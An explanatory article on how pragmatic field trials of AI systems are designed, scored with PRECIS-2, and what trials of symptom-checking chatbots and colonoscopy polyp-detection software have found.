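# Pragmatic field trials of AI systems: how they are designed and what they have found

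## Explanatory and pragmatic trials, and where AI tests fit

A pragmatic trial is an experiment that compares two courses of action under the conditions in which people would ordinarily take them. The idea comes from medicine, where such trials help doctors, hospitals and health services decide whether to adopt a treatment. Researchers now also run them on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots that advise people about symptoms, software that reads scans and assistants that write code.

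Most AI tests are instead capability tests, in which the system answers a fixed set of questions, such as those of a medical exam, and testers mark its answers. No user has to decide what to do with the answers. A high mark is useful to know about, but a patient who asks the same system for advice may leave out the important symptom, misread the reply or ignore it, and might have done just as well with a search engine. To find out whether the system helps its users, researchers have to compare people who have it with similar people who do not.

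### Random assignment

Comparing family doctors who already use an AI assistant with those who don't is a poor way to find out whether the assistant improves their diagnoses. The users may be younger or keener on technology, or may work in richer clinics, and any of these could explain a difference in results. A statistician can adjust only for differences that someone thought to record.

In a randomised trial of an AI assistant, a computer randomly assigns each doctor to one of two groups, called arms, and only one arm gets the assistant. Randomisation tends to balance the arms on every characteristic of the doctors, such as keenness or tiredness, whether or not anyone measured it, and larger trials tend to be better balanced. If the arms later differ by more than chance would plausibly produce, the assistant is the likely cause, because nothing else differed systematically between them.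 The arm without the assistant, called the control arm, shows roughly what would have happened in the other arm without it. Some trials randomise whole groups, such as clinics or all the patients of one doctor, which is called cluster randomisation.

A sound comparison of this kind gives a trial internal validity, meaning that the assistant caused the difference in that trial. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, settings, versions of the system and outcomes. Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) pointed out in *Making trials matter* that randomisation does little for external validity, and they thought trialists had given internal validity much more attention than the use of results elsewhere. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a primer for mental health researchers, divides the problem into whether a result extends to the wider population from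 which the participants came and whether it carries over to a partly different context. The second part is harder with AI because the product itself changes. A trial of last year's model is evidence about this year's only to the extent that the two behave alike when the same people use them.

### Two reasons to run a trial

In 1967 two French statisticians, Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch, argued that most trials of treatments were badly formulated because they mixed up two purposes, understanding treatments and deciding between them. An explanatory trial serves the first purpose by testing whether an intervention can work, and by what mechanism, under favourable and tightly controlled conditions. A pragmatic trial serves the second by testing which of two options people should choose under usual conditions, whatever the mechanism.

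Explanatory and pragmatic aims can require incompatible designs. *"Pragmatic" and "explanatory" attitudes to randomized trials* (Zwarenstein, 2016) retells an example that Schwartz and Lellouch invented, in which doctors want to know whether 30 days of a drug that sensitises a tumour to radiation improve radiotherapy. One arm gets the drug and then, on day 31, radiotherapy. If the purpose is to learn whether the drug sensitises tumours, the other arm should also wait until day 31 for radiotherapy, so that the drug is the only difference. If the purpose is to choose a treatment, the other arm should start radiotherapy at once, because no doctor who had decided against the drug would make a cancer patient wait a month for nothing. Each design leaves the other question open. If the drug arm does worse than patients who started at once, the drug may have failed, or it may have worked but helped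 less than the delay harmed. If the drug arm does better than patients who waited, a doctor still doesn't know whether the drug followed by radiotherapy is better than prompt radiotherapy alone. Only a trial with all three arms could answer both questions.

The same choice arises with AI. Suppose consulting a chatbot adds five minutes to an appointment. To isolate the value of its advice, a researcher would give the control doctors an extra five minutes too, perhaps with a textbook. To help a clinic decide whether to buy the chatbot, the researcher would keep the control doctors on their ordinary schedule and count the added time as a drawback of the chatbot.

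Medical writers often draw a related distinction between efficacy, the effect of an intervention under carefully controlled conditions, and effectiveness, its effect in routine practice. A capability test of an AI system measures neither, because it does not compare people who have the system with people who lack it.

Two randomized trials from 1986 show how much explanatory and pragmatic designs can differ. Both tested the same dose of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, in patients with heart attacks. The more explanatory one, ISAM, enrolled about 1,700 patients in specialist hospitals, excluded those over 75 and those who arrived more than six hours after their symptoms began, and gave the control arm a placebo infusion. It found no statistically significant difference in deaths at 21 days, and its report focused on enzyme levels and damage to heart muscle. The more pragmatic one,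 GISSI, enrolled 11,806 patients in 176 coronary care units, over 90% of those in Italy. Patients could enter up to twelve hours after symptoms began unless the drug was unsafe for them, and the control arm received the hospital's usual care. Deaths at 21 days were 10.7% with streptokinase and 13% without.

Zwarenstein credits the pragmatic design with GISSI's clearer answer, but GISSI was also about seven times larger, and size alone could account for the difference. The design partly explains the size, though, because simple entry rules and minimal data collection made it feasible to enrol a large share of a country's heart attack patients.

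GISSI shows that a pragmatic trial can be controlled, though "pragmatic" is often taken to mean uncontrolled. A central telephone service assigned the patients, the outcome was unambiguous, and the analysis included over 99% of those randomised. The investigators did not otherwise change the patients' care.

### From benchmark to routine use

Tests of AI systems can be ranked by how closely they resemble ordinary use. Fixed benchmarks, the simplest capability tests, resemble it least. They are cheap to run, anyone can repeat them, and they show whether a system has the basic knowledge a job requires. But their questions are written to have answers and include the details needed to reach them.

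A test can add conversation by having a second AI system play the patient or customer, so that the system under test has to ask for the information it needs. The simulated user may be too cooperative, answering every question in clear sentences and never losing patience partway through.

When a real person with an invented case replaces the simulation, the test includes human choices about what to type, when to stop and whether to believe the reply. A University of Oxford study in which members of the public used chatbots to judge symptoms is a test of this kind. Using real people also makes a randomised comparison possible, because some can be assigned to a control arm. But the participants' choices still have no consequences, because they are not ill and have read the symptoms off a page instead of feeling them.

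When an AI system is tested on real work under study conditions, researchers can measure real outcomes, such as whether sick patients recover or programmers finish code they need. But the participants may be volunteers with special training, and someone from the research team may be reminding them to use the tool. Researchers have to study routine use, without those reminders, to learn how often people use the system when nobody is checking (its uptake), what they do when it is slow, and whether a benefit lasts through staff turnover and software updates.

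This ladder ranks tests by realism, not by how strongly they support a causal claim. A company's logs of a million conversations come from routine use, but without a control arm they cannot show what the users would have done otherwise. A randomised experiment with invented cases gives stronger causal evidence but is less realistic. A test higher on the ladder is also not always the better one to run next. If an AI tool changes nothing in a busy clinic, the advice may have been wrong, doctors may have ignored good advice, or good advice may have called for a drug the pharmacy didn't stock. A simpler test can often distinguish these causes at a fraction of the cost.

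### The nine domains of PRECIS-2

"Real work under study conditions" and "routine use" each cover a wide range of designs. Trialists can describe a design more exactly with PRECIS-2, which rates nine features, or domains, of a trial from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015), in *The PRECIS-2 tool*, developed it with more than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers. The designers of a trial first settle its purpose, then score each planned choice, mark the scores on a wheel with nine spokes, and look for scores that don't fit the purpose. If they want to inform ordinary clinics but have planned to recruit only at a university hospital, they can change the plan before the trial starts.

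Loudon and colleagues used only medical examples, but their criteria carry over to AI fairly easily. They could be applied, for example, to a trial in which a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language, suggests diagnoses to family doctors.

| Domain | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Only doctors who pass a test of skill with the LLM, and only patients with a single clear complaint | Every doctor and patient who would encounter the LLM if clinics adopted it |
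| Recruitment | Advertisements and payments bring in volunteers | Patients enter by coming to ordinary appointments at a range of clinics |
| Setting | One university hospital with a strong computing department | Many clinics of the sort that would later use the LLM, slow internet included |
| Organisation | Engineers on site, additional nurses, a two-day course on writing prompts | Existing staff and computers, and no more training than any new customer would get |
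| Flexibility of delivery | The protocol fixes the model version, the prompt and the moment of use, and bans other aids | Clinics set up and update the LLM as they see fit, alongside their usual aids |
| Flexibility of adherence | Researchers check the logs, chase doctors who skip the LLM and remove those who persist | Doctors may use or ignore the LLM, with no more encouragement than in normal work |
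| Follow-up | Frequent additional visits, long questionnaires, recordings of consultations | No additional contact; outcomes come from ordinary records |
| Primary outcome | A specialist panel's grade for the doctors' notes | Whether patients recover, at a point in time that matters to them |
| Primary analysis | Only consultations in which the doctor opened the LLM | All consultations, by the arm to which chance assigned them |

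In a drug trial, the doctor delivers the treatment and the patient adheres to it or doesn't. A doctor using an LLM both receives the tool and provides the care. The table treats the clinic as delivering the LLM and the doctor as adhering, but a trial team could reasonably score the doctor's and the patient's adherence separately. *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* (Norton, Loudon and colleagues, 2021) introduced PRECIS-2-PS, a version of PRECIS-2 for trials aimed at the people who provide care, which suits many AI systems better.

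Additional resources lower the organisation score only if they would disappear after the trial. If every clinic that adopts the LLM will have to run the prompt-writing course, the course is part of the intervention. The protocol should describe it as such, and the price should include it.

A specialist's grade for a doctor's notes is a proxy outcome, a measure that stands in for the result people care about. Loudon and colleagues give the example of a programme to prevent falls among old people living at home. Its trial should count falls, because people join the programme to avoid falling. Bone density and muscle strength are proxies that are easier to change and may have some bearing on falls.

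The choice of analysis can change an AI trial's headline figure more than any other choice. Suppose that doctors open the LLM in 40% of consultations, and that it raises the rate of correct diagnosis by 10 percentage points in those consultations and has no effect in the rest. An intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the arm they were assigned to whether or not they used the system, will find a difference of about 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. This is the right figure for a clinic that is considering buying the LLM and expects similar uptake. The developer may prefer the 10-point figure, which answers the explanatory question but is hard to estimate without bias. Doctors probably open the LLM for harder cases, so comparing those cases with all the cases in the control arm undoes the randomisation.

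In a trial of the drug anturane after heart attacks, the investigators left some randomised patients out of their results. When a reanalysis requested by the US Food and Drug Administration included them, the drug's benefit was no longer statistically significant. Regulators have since expected intention-to-treat analysis even of explanatory trials.

Few trials score the same on every domain of the wheel. An AI trial might run in ordinary clinics with doctors free to ignore the tool (5 for setting and for adherence) but rely on a specialist panel for its main outcome (1). *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?* reviewed 54 trials on the loss of muscle in old age and found an average score of 3.86 for organisation and 2.28 for eligibility. The word "pragmatic" in a trial's title is therefore a weak guide to its design. Saesen, Lacombe and Huys (2023) concluded that pragmatic trials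 of cancer drugs were generally no more pragmatic than explanatory.

High PRECIS-2 scores also don't mean that a trial is of high quality. The tool covers only applicability, so a trial could score 5 on all nine domains and still have badly flawed randomisation. Designers need other tools to address bias and ensure clear description, including the reporting and design guidelines that now exist for AI trials.

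### How consistently people apply the scores

Scoring takes judgement, and published findings on how consistently raters score seem at first to conflict. Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2017), in *The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity*, recruited 19 trialists to score 15 trial protocols. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which approaches 1 when differences in score come from the trials and not from the raters. It exceeded 0.65 on seven of the nine domains and was lowest for recruitment (0.60) and adherence (0.57), which the protocols described in little detail. The team also tested whether the scores could separate trials that two of its members had judged more pragmatic from the rest. The estimates were better than chance on every domain, but with so few trials, every confidence interval included chance.

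Willis, Shiely and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective use of the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2 trial design tool*, got a much worse result. Two pairs of trained reviewers scored 30 published trials. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest values within pairs were 0.33 for follow-up and 0.32 for analysis. After each pair discussed its scores and reached a consensus, the two pairs agreed with each other no better.

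Much of this gap is probably statistical. The 2017 coefficients appear to describe the average score of a whole panel, which is steadier than any one person's. The adherence coefficient rose with the number of raters, from 0.24 with seven to 0.57 with twelve and 0.72 with eighteen, and one of the confidence limits, −0.54, is below the lowest possible value for a single-rater coefficient. By the standard conversion, the eligibility coefficient of 0.89 for twelve raters corresponds to about 0.40 for one rater, which is not far from what Willis and colleagues found. *Integrating pragmatic and implementation science randomized clinical trial approaches* reports the same pattern within a single study, in which seven raters scored two trials. The intraclass coefficients for their composite ratings ranged from 0.77 to 0.87, while the kappas ranged from 0.25 to 0.37.

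So a one-point difference between two trials' scores means very little. Larger differences are more believable, since the reviewers in the 2025 study came within one point of each other more than 70% of the time on eight domains. That figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because most of the trials had mainly pragmatic features, which left the scores less room to differ. Loudon and colleagues had already said that they built the tool for teams designing their own trials, who know the details, and not for outsiders grading finished ones. That seems fair, though their study did not test the tool for that use.

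### Is the distinction confused?

A more basic, philosophical objection accepts that trials lie on a continuum but holds that the distinction is still a poor guide to design, because it confuses the goal of a pragmatic trial with its features. The goal is to learn whether a treatment will work in practice. The features include broad eligibility, no pressure to adhere, and often no blinding, so patients and doctors know who is getting which treatment. Some of these features can frustrate the goal. If patients know that they have the new treatment and then rate their own symptoms, hope may raise the ratings, making the trial weaker evidence about the treatment than it seems. On this view, a claim that something will work in a given clinic is a prediction about that clinic, and even a realistic trial supplies only part of the support for it.

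Kent and Kitsios (2009) had already argued in *Against pragmatism* that extrapolating from a broad pragmatic trial to real patients may be as hazardous as extrapolating from a narrow explanatory one. The average result for a very mixed group can apply to hardly anyone in it. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* gives the example of an 80-year-old man with high blood pressure and kidney failure, whose doctor gets no specific answer from such an average. Another worry is that the word "usual" is vague. Any group of participants resembles some population, so with enough effort one could describe almost any trial as pragmatic for somebody.

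The developers of PRECIS-2 have answered part of this. Rafael Dal-Ré and colleagues had proposed that reviewers should class any trial with a placebo, blinding or a single site as fully explanatory. In *PRECIS-2 for retrospective assessment of RCTs in systematic reviews*, Zwarenstein, Thorpe and colleagues declined to do this. They score a trial's features rather than label the whole trial, and they argue that a blinded trial can still inform a decision. If a new treatment is expensive and patients report the outcome themselves, a health service may want to know whether the benefit comes from more than patients' belief in the treatment. Loudon and colleagues judge what is "usual" by the decision the trial is meant to inform. A trial in the most specialised intensive care units is pragmatic if its results are meant for those units, and much less so if they are meant for all units.

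This is a good answer to anyone who would sort trials into two categories, but it only half meets the philosophical objection, which never depended on those categories. It does offer a usable rule, which is to start from the decision the trial is meant to inform and keep a pragmatic feature only where it helps. In an AI trial, that could well mean letting doctors use the tool as they please without telling the outcome assessors which doctors had it. Zwarenstein and colleagues count an unobtrusive blinded assessor as a pragmatic choice anyway.

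They also accepted that PRECIS-2 had a gap and proposed a tenth domain for the comparator, in which the usual mix of care is the most pragmatic choice. This may be the hardest domain to score in AI trials because usual practice keeps changing. Doctors in the control arm may already have a chatbot on their phones. Trialists would ordinarily call that contamination, the exposure of the control arm to the system under test or a similar one, and try to prevent it. But a clinic deciding whether to adopt a new LLM needs to compare it with current practice, which includes those chatbots, and a trial that banned them would not make that comparison.

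## Members of the public using chatbots to judge symptoms

Many people now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before deciding whether to see a doctor. In a 2026 survey cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, 41% of those who used AI for health information gave this as a major reason. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots improve this decision in a randomised trial. Participants in the control arm could use whatever they would normally use at home, so the trial compared chatbots with ordinary practice.

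### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Each scenario addresses the reader as the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also describe the patient's daily life and medical history, including details irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to work out what to mention.

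The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid each of them £2.25. Data collection ran from August to October 2024. Participants in three arms had to consult an LLM at least once per scenario. Each of these arms used a different LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. Most people in the control arm used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per arm.

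Each participant answered two questions about a scenario. The first was which health service they needed: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, the hospital emergency department or an ambulance. An answer was correct only if it matched the one the three doctors had agreed on, so random guessing would score 20%.

For the second question, participants had to name every medical condition that had influenced their choice. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and the researchers merged their lists. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the merged list, even if it also named wrong ones. The scoring software allowed for misspellings.

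### What the models knew and what their users concluded

The researchers first gave the models the full scenarios and the same two questions. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the correct course of action in 56.3%. People using these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the correct course of action in less than 44.2%.

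People in the control arm were better than the chatbot users at naming relevant conditions. They named at least one in 47% of cases, according to the news site The Decoder, and their odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). They were also 1.57 times as likely to name one of the more serious "red flag" conditions. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group", which understates how much worse they did at naming conditions.

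The trial found no significant difference between any model and the control arm in how often people chose the right course of action. Across all arms, 43.0% of answers were correct, and people in every arm tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses per arm, the margin of error for comparing one model with the control arm is between five and six percentage points, so a large benefit is very unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one.

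The course of action is the more important outcome, because it determines what care a sick person would receive. Accuracy on this outcome fell from 56% for the models alone to about 43% when people used them, a smaller drop than the one for identifying conditions, from 95% to 34%. The scoring of conditions may exaggerate the loss, because a model that lists many conditions needs only one of them to be right, while participants who used chatbots named 1.33 on average. The comparison for course of action is fairer because everyone had to choose only one.

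### Where information was lost

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. During the conversations, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, well below their scores when given the full scenarios. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario, to see why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant gave more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

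Some participants gave a good description and still got bad advice. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One of them added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the illness. In a third, the model gave a participant in the UK part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

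More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. Relevant conditions came up in about two-thirds of conversations but in only about a third of final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants gave in their answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have scored about 34%, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. The models also contributed to this, since they mixed good and poor suggestions and left people without medical training to choose between them.

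### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested whether exams and simulations, which are much cheaper than trials, could predict these failures. For the exams, they took 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a widely used benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it.

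The models' exam scores were nearly always higher than their users' scores and barely correlated with them. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a condition correctly while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Some of the exam scores are based on few questions (six for tinnitus, for example), which would weaken any correlation but can't explain gaps of 60 points.

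For the simulation, the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient. They gave it a scenario, told it to use lay language and pretend to have no medical knowledge, and let it consult each of the three models. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the correct course of action 57.3% of the time, much better than real people did.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either in all ten attempts or in none, while real people's choices varied. The researchers fitted a line relating people's scores on each scenario to those of the simulated patients. A slope of 1 would mean that people scored about ten points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For the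 course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. These low values are not very surprising, because all-or-nothing scores tend to flatten such a line. For naming conditions, the slopes were close to zero or negative, so the simulation had no predictive value there.

This is evidence against one simulator with one set of instructions. A simulator built from transcripts of real users, including their omissions and closed questions, might do better, but researchers would still need to check it against real users.

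Simulated patients are more useful for narrower questions. *ELICITED* (2026), a benchmark based on health records, has each model interview the same simulated patient and measures which facts the model's questions bring out. Keeping the patient constant makes this a sensible way to compare how well models ask questions, but it can't show whether a frightened person would act on the advice.

### Dividing up the gap

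Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate how much of the fall from 95% to 34% a better benchmark could have revealed. A benchmark score predicts performance with users only if certain assumptions hold, for example that users describe their symptoms as fully as doctors would. The researchers dropped these assumptions one at a time and recorded the score after each step.

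| What the score measures | Score | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the doctors' full scenario | 95% | |
| The model's answer to a single message in a participant's own words | 83% | 12 points |
| The model's suggestions over a conversation of several messages | 64% | 19 points |
| The participant's own answer after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

In their notation, R_B is performance on the benchmark, R_D is performance in use, and Γ_a is the change from dropping assumption a. The gap is then approximately the sum of the changes:

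R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a, or here 34 − 95 = −12 − 19 − 30 = −61.

Raman and colleagues call the first two assumptions task assumptions, because they can be tested with conversation data alone. Researchers can collect messages from real users, compare them with the benchmark's questions, and rewrite the benchmark if the two differ. The last 30 points depend on an outcome assumption, that the user will end up with the model's answer. Testing that requires data on what people decide or what happens to them, which a benchmark can't provide, however realistic its questions, because it has no users.

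The drop attributed to each change depends on which change comes first. Suppose the researchers had switched to conversation first and kept the doctors' wording. A model that receives the whole case in the first message needs little further information, so its score might have fallen only from 95% to, say, 90%. Switching to the participants' wording would then have lowered it to 64%. Wording would account for 26 points of the total drop and conversation for five, although the first and last scores would be the same.

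Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figures only to judge which assumptions most need testing. They add that the two task assumptions together account for 31 points in either order. That is true if the participant's decision remains the last step, but the 30 points attributed to that decision might also change if it came earlier. People might find a model's answer to a complete, well-written case clearer and adopt it more often. The trial had no arm that tested this, so the roughly equal split between task and outcome assumptions also depends on the order chosen.

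Only part of the 30-point loss at the last step comes from people ignoring good advice. A conversation counts as a success if any of the model's suggestions is relevant, even if it appears among several wrong ones, so some of the loss comes from how the model presented its suggestions. Developers could try to reduce this by having models commit to one clear recommendation, but they would need another trial with people to find out whether that worked.

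Raman and colleagues propose making such assumptions visible with BenchmarkCards, short forms that a benchmark's designers fill in once. On the card for the trial's scenarios, the designers would state that doctors wrote the cases, each case contains all the necessary information, the model gets a single prompt, and its answer counts as the final decision. A health service considering a chatbot for patients would check each statement against its own plans and find that patients describe their own symptoms, may leave some out, exchange several messages with the chatbot, and make the final decision themselves.

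The health service would then test the task assumptions on a sample of real conversations before running behavioural studies or randomised trials on the outcome assumptions that matter most. This order seems sensible, since the cheaper tests come first. However, Raman and colleagues have not validated the cards, and a card can show that an assumption fails without showing how much performance will suffer.

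### How pragmatic was the trial?

PRECIS-2 helps separate the trial's realistic features from its artificial ones. The organisation was close to ordinary use, since participants got a chat window and no training in writing prompts. The comparator was what people would otherwise have done. The researchers also compared participants by assigned arm, although they excluded 101 people who dropped out, in similar numbers from each arm. They also replaced 98 people whose chat software failed.

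Other features were much more explanatory. Participants came from a paid online panel. The trial required use of the chatbot, so it does not show whether people would choose to consult one. The main outcome was what people said they would do about an invented illness. Raman and colleagues describe the trial as deployment, but their 61 points do not include the further step from answering on a form to going to hospital.

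These features could bias the result in either direction. People earning £2.25 may put less effort into a conversation than someone with chest pain would, and they can't say where it hurts if the scenario doesn't mention it, as a real patient could. On the other hand, the participants had a clear written account of their symptoms, which a sick person lacks, and they weren't frightened. Trials with real patients would settle this, but Bean and colleagues recommend moving towards more realistic conditions only once chatbots succeed with scenarios, to limit the risk to participants.

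The scenarios may also have favoured the control arm. The researchers drafted them from British clinical guidance and chose common conditions, for which the NHS website is likely to be a good source. Bean and colleagues note that results might differ for rarer illnesses or unusual symptoms.

### Would newer models do better?

Developers have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues accept that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that this improvement would necessarily carry over to users. Their figures for naming conditions support this doubt. The models already scored 94.9% when given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could add only about five percentage points. Most of the drop in accuracy when people used the models came from what users told them and what they took from the replies. A newer model could still help a great deal if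 it asked better questions and gave clearer advice, but benchmark scores would not measure that.

Choosing the right course of action is different, because the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, which left plenty of room for improvement. Yet in *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a test of 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, accuracy did not improve overall with newer models, and the best result, 78%, came from o1-mini, a model from 2024. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to this kind of finding, attributes part of the failure to how testers asked the questions. All of these are capability tests, so they can't settle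 whether people would now do better with a chatbot than without one.

No repeat of the Oxford trial with the models of 2026 appears to have been published, so the closest evidence comes from trials with other designs. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues had lay people judge what care a case needed before and after using a tool. Accuracy barely changed with an LLM (54.8% before and 54.2% after) but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a symptom checker, an app built for this purpose. So software advice can help people judge such cases, and the Oxford trial is not the only one in which using an LLM did not improve people's judgements.

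A much larger trial in China finished collecting data in July 2025. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, it planned to enrol 6,360 adults. Each would judge one of 48 cases unaided, then judge it again using either DeepSeek (a Chinese LLM) or a search engine. The rules barred the search-engine arm from using chatbots, which is an explanatory rather than pragmatic choice of comparator. The trial's registration lists no results.

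The most encouraging evidence comes from chatbots that ask users for information they leave out. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among people who later reported a doctor's diagnosis, the four interviewing versions included it in their top five suggestions about 28% more often on average. Letting the models choose their own questions did not significantly reduce accuracy compared with a standard medical interview.

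This suggests that developers can recover much of the information users leave out, even without a more knowledgeable model. It is still unclear whether users then make better decisions, because Breda and colleagues had no arm without AI and did not score what people chose to do.

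## AI that reads images during cancer screening

Software that reads medical images receives the same image as the doctor, whereas chatbots rely on users who often leave out symptoms the model needs. Image-reading software can still fail to help if the doctor dismisses a correct warning or would have found the disease anyway. These tools dominate trials of medical AI, and researchers have tested two kinds on an unusually large scale, one that marks growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy and one that helps radiologists read breast X-rays.

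### How software finds polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The aim is to find polyps (small growths) and remove those that might become cancer. Most bowel cancers develop from adenomas, one type of polyp. Endoscopists missed about 22% of polyps in studies where patients had two colonoscopies back to back, according to Seager, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Trial protocol for COLO-DETECT*.

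Computer-aided detection software analyses the camera's video in real time, draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp and often plays a sound. The endoscopist then decides whether to remove the growth, take a sample or ignore the box. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it can't detect a polyp behind a fold unless the endoscopist brings the polyp into view.

Colonoscopy trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, with about 3% fewer cancers after colonoscopy for each additional percentage point.

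### Controlled trials and routine practice

Controlled trials have generally favoured the software. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 meta-analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues of 44 randomised trials, in which the software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

The British COLO-DETECT trial found a similar gain under fairly ordinary conditions. In *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*, Seager, Sharp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,032 patients at 12 NHS hospitals to colonoscopy with or without GI Genius, one of the main detection devices. The detection rate was 56.6% with the device and 48.4% without it (95% confidence interval for the difference 3.9 to 12.7 percentage points). Medtronic, which sells the device, funded the trial.

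Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, tested the same device with as little interference as possible. They installed it for three months in Stanford's largest outpatient endoscopy unit, with the supplier's standard training and small reminder signs on the monitors, and did not share their expectations with the endoscopists. The detection rate was 40.1% with the device, compared with 41.8% in the same number of earlier colonoscopies. The endoscopists used the device in 97.2% of colonoscopies, so low uptake can't explain the result.

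The study was not randomised, so Ladabaum and colleagues allowed for changes over time by comparing the change at this unit with the change at five Stanford units that had no device. The odds of finding an adenoma were 1.14 times as high with the device (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.56), a difference that was not statistically significant. COLO-DETECT's odds ratio of 1.47 lies inside that confidence interval, so Ladabaum and colleagues overstated the conflict when they wrote that their results "contrast sharply" with those of randomised trials. With 619 colonoscopies in each period at the main site, the study was too small to show whether the device helped.

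A much larger trial in routine practice has since found a benefit. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) analyzes more than 334,000 colonoscopies at the Veterans Health Administration (VA), which provides health care to former members of the US military. The VA randomly chose which facilities would get GI Genius first. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it, a gain of 4.9 percentage points relative to the others.

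This is smaller than the eight-point increase in the pooled trials, but those trials tested many devices on patients with fewer adenomas. Comparing relative increases for the same device removes most of the gap. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled seven randomised trials of this device and found a 12% relative increase in the detection rate. The VA's 4.9 points are a relative increase of about 10%, and that figure includes colonoscopies in which the endoscopist left the device off.

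### Why some studies found nothing

Some randomised trials in everyday settings found no benefit, as did a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies, so a lack of randomisation probably doesn't fully explain the disappointing results. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a trial with 914 patients of experienced examiners, found detection rates of 34.5% with software and 32.9% without. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, found rates of 38.4% with software and 37.7% without.

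The trials' small size better explains these two results. By a standard calculation, the margin of error was about six percentage points in the first trial and between eight and nine in the second, so neither could rule out a gain as large as the VA's. A trial needs almost 1,500 patients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 40%. The devices also differed, and some may be worse than GI Genius.

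The evidence on operator skill is mixed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period with GI Genius. Among endoscopists who had done fewer than 1,000 colonoscopies, the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the device. Among the more experienced, it fell from 28.3% to 26.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving the software to trainees first.

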